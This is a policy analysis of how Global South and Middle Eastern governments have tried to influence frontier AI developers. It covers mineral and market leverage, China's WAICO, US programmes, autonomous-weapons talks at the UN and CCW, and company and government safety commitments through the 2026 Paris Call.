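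Israel's main asset is its engineers. Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, and Israeli teams design much of the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work together. In January 2025, the American government nevertheless placed Israel in a middle tier of countries with limits on chip imports, under a rule that the next administration cancelled that May. Israel was an early member of Pax Silica but has not publicly used its position to ask for safety measures.

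Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026, a stronger demand than any of these countries has made, but it lacks their leverage over the developers. It is not among the known founders of China's new AI organisation or the countries that joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

### Cobalt, platinum and a lesson from rare earths

The DRC mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries, and is a leading source of tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. South Africa mines about 70% of the world's platinum. They argue that the AI industry depends on African minerals while other countries take most of the profit and make nearly all the decisions. At the UN in September 2026, South Africa asked for more mineral processing in Africa and a say in the rules for AI, while the DRC supported a fund for capacity building.

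The DRC has used its minerals to seek a better price and security. In February 2025 it stopped cobalt exports because the price was too low, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price rose sharply. In December it signed a partnership that offered American investors better access to its minerals, when it wanted American help to end the war in its east. South Africa has called for independent evaluation of frontier models but has not threatened to withhold platinum from anyone who refuses it.

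Such a threat would probably not work well. A chip contains very little of these metals, so a developer that spends billions on chips could pay several times the usual price for them without changing its plans. A cobalt shortage would hurt car and battery makers first. The DRC also does not control the whole supply chain, since much of the processing takes place in China, which refines most of the world's cobalt.

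China's use of rare earths shows that stronger control over minerals can influence American technology policy. China refines about 90% of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced wide export controls on them. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in which both governments suspended some of their restrictions for a year. But China had a near-monopoly on processing, a large economy and a willingness to accept retaliation, whereas the DRC has a near-monopoly on one kind of ore.

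African governments might have more success asking for modest terms in mining agreements, such as computing time for their universities or help with testing, which an American or Chinese buyer could grant at little cost. Such terms would help pay for capacity but would not restrain AI developers.

### Markets and the threat to withhold them

India can offer users and engineers to frontier AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there, more than in any country except the United States. Cai and Guan list India's market and its public digital systems for identity and payments among the advantages that allow it to "amplify its voice" in AI policy. American companies also employ very large numbers of Indian engineers, but the Indian government can't easily withdraw them from private jobs abroad.

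India has tried at least once to use access to its market to make AI safer. In March 2024, its technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Founders and investors protested that this would slow Indian companies. Two weeks later, the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels instead.

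The episode shows why a large market is hard to use as leverage. The loudest objections came from Indian start-ups, which depended on the same models and feared the same paperwork. India also wanted foreign investment in data centres. By the New Delhi summit in 2026, it was asking for voluntary commitments, including tests in more languages, rather than setting conditions on access to its market.

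In January 2026 three smaller markets, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. X, the social network where Grok operates, then restricted the editing of pictures of real people. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised or introduced safeguards.

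This case nearly passes the test of influence. X lacked adequate safeguards, the governments asked for them, and the company changed its product. But Britain, the EU and California were also pressing the company over the same images, and would probably have got much of the change without the Asian bans. The dispute also concerned a visible harm that one product was causing to identifiable people. A ban over a danger that a model might pose in future would be harder to justify, especially to people who use the model every day.

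A ban, like the cut-off right that Mia Mottley wanted for Barbados, does little about misuse from abroad, and a ban in Malaysia costs the developer only its Malaysian revenue. Threats to close a market are more serious when several governments act within days of each other, as these three did, because companies start to wonder which government will act next.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

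While developing countries looked for ways to bargain, China and the United States offered them technology and membership in new groups. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. The offer included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

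Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an intergovernmental AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its declared aim is to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi called the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South.

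The fullest list of founders comes from Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a page for Indian students preparing for civil service exams:

- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- Asia and the Middle East: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman and Pakistan.
- Europe and Central Asia: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
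- Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

The list comes from an exam site, which is a weak source, but it has the right total and the same ten African members as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. "Congo" usually means the Republic of the Congo, not the DRC. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list, and India is the only founding member of BRICS that did not join.

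Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on to WAICO at the end of July. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a Fudan University institute, describes the signing ceremony for several of them. These eight brought WAICO to 13 African signatories, one more than the New Delhi AI summit declaration had, and 12 Commonwealth members. By November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was putting the number of founding members at 38.

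WAICO's powers look modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. None of the official descriptions gives WAICO the right to inspect models or impose duties on developers. Countries that signed the agreement still have to formally join. China ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo said China was the first to do so.

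Standards could eventually matter for safety. If the members agreed on a way to test models and China required its own developers to use it, small countries would have helped write a rule that applied to developers such as Alibaba. China would have to want this, since nobody else could enforce the rule. Guo instead stressed practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

Other Chinese programmes address some of the same topics. The plans China released at the Shanghai conference include one for AI cooperation and development, which lists security governance among its eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) mentions another plan, on ethics. Brookings reported that a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. A ministry that wants to learn how to test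 AI could find this useful, though it would be learning partly from the developers' home government.

Open-weight models are probably the most valuable part of China's offer. A government can download one, adapt it to a local language and run it on its own servers, and the developer can't later take it away. The government still needs chips and skilled staff, and it has to do its own safety work, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

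Some Chinese academics doubt that selling more technology is enough. *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), a commentary by 申 and a colleague at China Agricultural University, argues that the Global South has adopted digital services faster than it has built the data, skills and public institutions to govern them. They want governments to have the local capacity to assess risks and maintain systems, instead of only buying them. For example, an agricultural model trained on data from large farms may serve smallholders badly even if it works as designed.

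### The American offer

The American AI Exports Program is one of the United States' two main programmes. Trump ordered it in July 2025 to sell foreign governments complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from American public lenders. The packages must include security measures, which protect the buyer against hackers but give it no say in how the developer trains or tests a model.

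The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Israel and Singapore were among the early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in January and February 2026. Brookings reported that ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington that June, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Five were Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Kazakhstan, the EU, and the EU members Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

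| | WAICO | Pax Silica | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An international agreement that members have to ratify | A non-binding declaration | An American government programme |
| Run from | Shanghai | The State Department | The Commerce Department |
| Countries | 38 founding members | 24 signatories, including the EU | Open to buyers that Washington accepts |
| Offer | Training, standards and open-source models | Investment and projects in the supply chain | Packages of American technology, with finance |
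| Reference to safety | A general aim | Secure supply | Security of the systems sold |

Funding for Pax Silica is limited so far. In July 2026 the State Department advertised three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, so the total could not exceed $150 million. The plan is to build a digital platform that checks where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and speeds up their shipment. Panama's ports and customs service will test it first. The United States needs Panama's position on a major trade route, but the pilot gives Panama no influence over the models that run on the chips.

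### Who joined both

Kazakhstan is the only country that clearly appears on both lists. It joined Pax Silica at the end of June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and has uranium and other minerals that both the United States and China want, so it has good reason to avoid choosing sides.

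Kenya signed the WAICO agreement while remaining in the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States but not China. Kenyan officials could compare how the two groups test models and bring methods from one to the other. Brazil joined WAICO a month after France invited it to the G7 summit as a partner country.

Most countries have leaned towards either the United States or China. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama chose the American partnership, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela chose the Chinese organisation. In the Gulf, Oman joined WAICO, while Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica. A country can formally join both, as Kazakhstan shows, but governments seem to expect that doing so would have drawbacks.

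### Bargaining power or dependence on one supplier?

Rivalry between the United States and China should help smaller states, because a seller with a competitor has to offer better terms. The Emirates are the best example. Supporters in Washington of chip sales to the Emirates argued that China would supply the chips if American companies could not, and G42's earlier links with Huawei made this believable. The two powers have also competed to offer developing countries training, including in their two UN resolutions in 2024.

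Yet G42 gained from the rivalry by giving up Chinese equipment, and its threat to buy that equipment gave it the most bargaining power before it started removing it. Once a country has filled its data centres with Nvidia chips, written software for them and trained its engineers on them, the seller can raise prices or add conditions with less risk of losing the customer. A country that relies on Huawei faces the same problem, possibly with slower chips.

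Smaller states may not even get that first round of bargaining. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system on Huawei chips, just after the US government warned that using them could violate American export controls. Her office withdrew the statement within a day. Malaysia later joined WAICO, which suggests that membership of a Chinese organisation is easier to accept, or less likely to meet US opposition, than a large order of Chinese chips.

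American models carry a political risk too. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued that the Trump administration had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI by placing an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. A government that builds its tax office or hospitals around one closed model has to consider that Washington, as well as the developer, might restrict access to it. Open weights reduce this risk, and US-Chinese rivalry has probably made Chinese companies more eager to publish them.

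The claim about bargaining power therefore holds best for countries that own something scarce and have not yet committed to either side. For a poor country with little to sell, the competition brings more offers of useful training and free models, but neither side comes to depend on that country. Cai and Guan expect Southern countries to cooperate loosely on particular subjects, such as affordable compute and local-language data, rather than form a united third bloc. They also recommend contract terms that let a buyer move its data and services to another supplier.

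Such terms would also make safety demands more credible, since a buyer that can leave is better placed to insist on seeing test results or hearing about serious incidents. Neither the American nor the Chinese programme is known to promise buyers that information. If both were competing for the contract, a government refused by one could at least ask the other.

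## Military AI and what large majorities have achieved

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many developing countries have wanted binding rules on them for over a decade, much longer than they have been discussing frontier AI. The AI summits have largely avoided military uses, as did the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly in two other settings.

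Many of the same governments have made the same demand about military AI in two settings. One is a series of General Assembly resolutions, which pass by majority but are not binding. The other is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can write new binding rules, but only if none of them objects. The results therefore give a fair idea of what a large majority can achieve when a single country can block a decision and when it cannot.

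### A demand from the South

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) dates the first efforts at global rules for military AI to around 2009. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and UN human rights expert, called for a moratorium, and Pakistan became the first country to ask for a ban. By 2018 African governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, also wanted binding rules.

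Some of these governments expect to be targets of autonomous weapons. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. That may overstate their autonomy, since many drones still have a human operator. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

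Three regional meetings turned the demand into joint texts:

- **Latin America and the Caribbean.** More than 30 governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. Their communiqué asked for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.
- **CARICOM.** The Caribbean Community made the same request in Port of Spain in September 2023. Its members also worried that the weapons could reach armed groups and criminals, which is a serious prospect for islands with small security forces.
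- **West Africa.** Members of the regional bloc ECOWAS met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. They also wanted a binding instrument, and they insisted on human control over the use of force.

These texts had what the Kigali declaration on AI lacked, a short demand that anyone could look for in a later draft.

The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, did not call for negotiations on a treaty. Instead, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The British branch of the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the resolution as a significant step, Computer Weekly reported. In 2025, the Assembly came closer to calling for negotiations when it asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA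 resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Other demands were more successful. The 2025 resolution warns of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", which Caribbean countries had worried about. The draft that the CCW's expert group has been negotiating includes both the division into prohibited and regulated weapons and human control, though the May 2025 version used the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

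The regional groups deserve only part of the credit for this. According to Stop Killer Robots, governments from several regions developed the 2023 resolution, building on a statement that 70 states had made the year before. Austria led the work. SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international law* notes that António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also called for a treaty by 2026. The Belén communiqué came eight months before their appeal, so the Latin American countries were not following it, but Austria would probably have proposed a resolution without them.

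### The General Assembly votes

The Assembly votes twice on each of these resolutions, first in its disarmament committee, where every member has a seat, and then in plenary. The committee votes are the easiest to compare across years.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Some of the main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For: France, UK, US. Against: India, Russia. Abstaining: China, Israel |
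| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For: France, UK, US. Against: Russia. Abstaining: China, India, Israel |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against: Russia, US |

In October 2026 the committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth time, and 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The number in favour has varied mostly with attendance. Between 91% and 93% of the states that took part voted for each of the first three resolutions.

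The plenary vote in December 2023 was 152 in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. A year later it was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the difference from that year's committee vote to added support from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

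Several states in the Global South and the Middle East have held back. Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in the 2023 committee vote, while Mali and Niger joined Russia and India in voting against. India argued that the CCW was the right place for the subject because the main military powers belong to it. India also has a large army and weapons programmes of its own. Türkiye makes and exports armed drones, which may explain why a government that wants a UN convention on AI has been so cautious about this one.

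The clearest practical result of the votes was a new forum. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York in 2025, the first open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* points out. About a third of UN members have not joined the CCW and had no vote in its talks. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments had become frustrated with the CCW's lack of progress. After the New York talks, Stop Killer Robots wanted a second round and a resolution setting the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but the resolution that governments adopted sent the subject back to the CCW.

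### Consensus in Geneva

The CCW's expert group had a mandate from 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising one draft, which delegates called the rolling text. Brazil did much to gather support for it, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025 and 47 a year later. The African Group, which represents the African parties, endorsed a binding instrument in March 2026 and in September called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

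By then 76 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The same monitors have recorded 130 states that support a binding instrument in general, and a resolution received about 160 votes, so support shrinks as the proposal becomes more specific.

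Speaking time in the talks was not proportional to the size of the two camps. Only 49 countries spoke at the March session, some of them on behalf of groups. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. In September the three most frequent speakers were Russia, the United States and South Korea. Sending experts to a week of technical talks in Geneva is expensive for a small ministry, and countries can't respond to each new amendment through a group statement, however many of them it represents.

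On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

The decision on a treaty came at the CCW's Review Conference in November. Brazil, Mexico and Panama, with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

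The result was another two-year mandate, under which the experts are to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The 2023 mandate covered only "elements of an instrument". Governments will decide only afterwards whether the instrument is legally binding, which was the majority's main concern and is as unsettled as it was three years ago.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the legal dispute. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's argument has some merit, since deliberately attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. But most participating governments replied that those laws were not written for automated targeting decisions. If a machine mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, for example, it may be very hard to show who broke the law.

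Reactions to the outcome were mixed. The Swiss chair called it a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

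### The voluntary texts

While the treaty talks continued, other governments promoted non-binding texts. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague that the Netherlands had organised with South Korea. That summit became the first in a series on responsible military AI. Unlike most of the treaty proposals, the non-binding texts cover military AI in general, including software that helps commanders choose targets.

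| Text | Endorsements | Some endorsers from Africa, Asia and the Middle East | Some that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Bahrain, Israel, Japan, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye | China, India, Russia |
| The Hague, Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 | China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | India, Israel, Russia |
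| Seoul, Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 | Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | China, India, Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | South Korea | China, United States |

The Hague text is mostly general. Natorski quotes its prediction that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations". The Seoul text is more specific and includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kenya and Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain. This gave Kenya a larger role than any African government had at the frontier AI summit held there four months earlier.

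Governments stayed out for different reasons. India has preferred to keep discussions of military AI in the CCW and considers a binding instrument premature. Countries that want a treaty have reason to be wary of a voluntary text, because the treaty's opponents can offer it as a substitute. The American position in Geneva this November supports that concern. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear giving an adversary an advantage. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe.

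Fewer countries signed the military AI summit text in A Coruña than in Seoul, while the frontier AI summits gained signatories. Apparently, even a voluntary text is not guaranteed wide support when it affects what armies do.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Majorities put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda despite Russian opposition, opened the talks to every state and made it awkward for the CCW to do nothing. They could not make the military powers negotiate a treaty. If the General Assembly gave the UN Global Dialogue a mandate to draft rules for frontier models, states might likewise produce a respectable text after several years without agreeing on whether it binds anyone.

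The majority could also negotiate a weapons treaty outside the consensus process, an option that some observers and former military officials want states to consider, according to Reuters. Governments negotiated treaties this way on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban ended production in dozens of countries and made the weapon less acceptable elsewhere. The ban has since weakened because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it out of fear of Russia.

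Without the large powers, a frontier AI treaty would achieve less than a weapons treaty. Many countries make or buy armed drones, so a weapons treaty would still restrain some armies even if it bound only the countries that chose to join. If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty on frontier models, it would directly cover hardly any of the developers.

Another difference is that armies buy and use weapons on their governments' orders, whereas private companies, as Chesterman points out, make many of the important decisions about frontier AI. A government that signed a treaty on frontier AI would therefore need a domestic law, and inspectors who understand the models, before the treaty could have any effect.

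Autonomous weapons are also easier to define than frontier models, because a weapon does one recognisable thing, while a frontier model has thousands of uses and the most advanced models change every few months. Even so, agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons took until September 2026. Negotiators in Geneva can build on the established laws of war, but there is no close equivalent for frontier AI.

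The majority for a ban on autonomous weapons exists mainly because most of its members would give up little. They don't make these weapons and would rather not face them. Many of the same governments want frontier AI for their schools, hospitals and companies, and they disagreed openly at the UN in September 2026 about whether to restrain its developers, so a treaty on frontier AI does not have a ready bloc of 160 votes.

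Governments apply their principles inconsistently, even on weapons. Chesterman observes that many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Governments might be just as lenient towards a dangerous frontier model built by an ally.

Military and civilian AI also increasingly overlap. At the Global Dialogue in July, Guterres warned that powerful AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). A treaty on autonomous weapons would apply to an army's use of a frontier model to select and attack targets, but not to a company training the model, testing it or selling it to a bank.

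## What reached the companies and states that build frontier models

Frontier developers face some constraints even without a treaty. The EU and California have passed laws, the US government sees some models before release, and the companies have made voluntary commitments. If a Global South or Middle Eastern government has changed how developers behave, there should be some trace of it in these laws, commitments or pre-release arrangements.

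### Where the existing constraints came from

| Constraint | Who decided on it | Legally binding? | Known role of Global South and Middle Eastern governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU governments and the European Parliament | Yes | None |
| Disclosure of safety protocols and incidents | California | Yes | None |
| US government access before release | The White House, federal agencies and developers | No | None |
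| US limits on foreign access to models | The US government | Yes | None |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Developers, later encouraged by Britain and South Korea | No | None, though two Emirati organisations signed the Seoul commitments |
| US-Chinese understandings | The two governments | No | None |

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. EU governments and the European Parliament added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and agreed on the Act a month after the Bletchley summit. Governments outside the EU had no vote, but their countries may still benefit, since a company that tests a model for Europe often sells the same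 model elsewhere, for example in Kenya.

According to Brookings, the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. These obligations mostly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not the training of frontier models.

In the United States, government testing of frontier models is voluntary. Under an order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before its release. Officials choose the covered models through a classified process, and the order rules out compulsory licences. According to Brookings, the order doesn't specify what officials should look for in those 30 days. NIST's AI centre agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to evaluate their models before release, and reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May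 2026. Neither the order nor the agreements entitle another government to see a model or its test results.

The understandings between the United States and China are also bilateral. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Kenya had co-hosted the military AI summit in Seoul, whose text contained a similar principle. But the principle had been part of American nuclear policy since 2022, and China had not endorsed the Seoul text. Biden and Xi met in Lima during a regional summit, but there is no sign that Peru influenced their agreement. No third government is known to have shaped the narrow agreement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September 2026.

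### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies and research organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, during the Seoul summit, and a few more joined later. They promised to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable
- refrain from developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds
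- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025

The third promise is stronger than anything governments have asked of developers in a summit declaration. In its timeline of AI summits, the Council of the EU describes the commitments more modestly, as a promise to improve risk management and transparency. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same risk. According to TVC News, governments and companies expected the Paris summit to define common thresholds, but it did not.

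The signatories from the United Arab Emirates were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi that builds the Falcon models. G42 published its framework in February 2025, with thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities. The Technology Innovation Institute is not known to have published a comparable one. About a dozen signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but several companies larger than G42 had not.

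Neither organisation builds frontier models. In its framework, G42 makes promises about its own conduct, while OpenAI has a separate policy for the models that will run in G42's data centres. The commitments therefore gave the Emirates some credibility but no control over OpenAI.

The commitments gave some governments a role. Companies were to consider evaluations by their "home governments", among others, and could seek those governments' input on thresholds. This put the United States in a strong position and gave the United Arab Emirates a say over its own developers. No signatory was based in Kenya or Chile, whose ministers met in Seoul the next day, and the text gave no equivalent role to governments whose citizens only use the models.

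Company safety frameworks also predated the summit. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. British officials had asked developers for their safety policies before Bletchley. Britain and South Korea can claim to have spread the practice, but governments in the Global South had no visible part in it. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

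### What companies promised in New Delhi

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve testing across languages and cultures, especially for users in the Global South.

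India wanted both results and, as host, had the power to ask for them. But the companies were already doing some of this work, so a company could sign in New Delhi without starting anything new. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use its model Claude since February 2025. OpenAI had released a study of ChatGPT use in September 2025 and a test of AI in 12 Indian languages that November.

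That also makes delivery hard to judge. A new usage report from Anthropic in late 2026 would fulfil the first promise, but Anthropic would probably have published one anyway. Better evidence would be data for countries that the earlier reports barely covered, or a model that a company held back because it failed a test in Telugu. No company is publicly known to have delayed a model for that reason. The language-data coalition that the Gates Foundation formed in September 2026 is doing related work with several of the same companies, but it is separate and has its own funding.

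The case that India influenced the companies is strongest for the choice of subjects. Without an Indian host, the companies would probably not have made a joint promise about languages at a summit. The Seoul commitments had included a promise not to release a model that was too dangerous, and the New Delhi commitments added nothing comparable.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal that asked for much more than the last two summit declarations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, 21 from 20 countries (two were from Finland) and one from the European Commission.

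| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the European Commission |
| North America | Canada |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

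Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries had backed the call by 25 September, and 32 had by 20 November. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) noted that several of the biggest AI powers were missing on 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

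The text calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It says governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

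Because the first demand is addressed to companies, "mandatory" could mean required by law or by a rule that each developer sets for itself and can change. The Call only proposes exploring the institution, which falls well short of the UN convention that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, requested the day after his foreign minister signed the Call.

The passage on inequality calls for tighter oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in who benefits from AI. This addresses a concern of many Southern governments. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council two days later that slowing frontier AI must not become a form of gatekeeping. His speech came too late to influence the wording, and Pakistan was not among the launch signatories. Kenya or South Africa may have asked for the passage, but no public drafts exist to show it. Norway and Finland also had reason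 to write it themselves, since they wanted African signatures.

South Africa has a better claim to the Call's substance. On 13 September, eight days before the launch, President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS for independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and safeguards that strengthen as capabilities grow. All three subjects appear in the Call in some form. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for common baselines and evaluation in July, and collecting 22 signatures probably took longer than eight days, so Ramaphosa may have already known the text and been preparing BRICS for it. He deserves credit for supporting these demands in two very different groups of countries, but he may not have originated them.

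The Emirates signed too, although they had not been known to ask for safety in return for their data centres and investments. By signing, they publicly asked for independent evaluators to have enough access to frontier models, and they could now ask the same of the companies they invest in.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France secured the backing of governments and AI developers for the same text on 9 November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people joined the talks, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

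The full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three main commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository.
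2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.
3. **Warning.** Governments and developers will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

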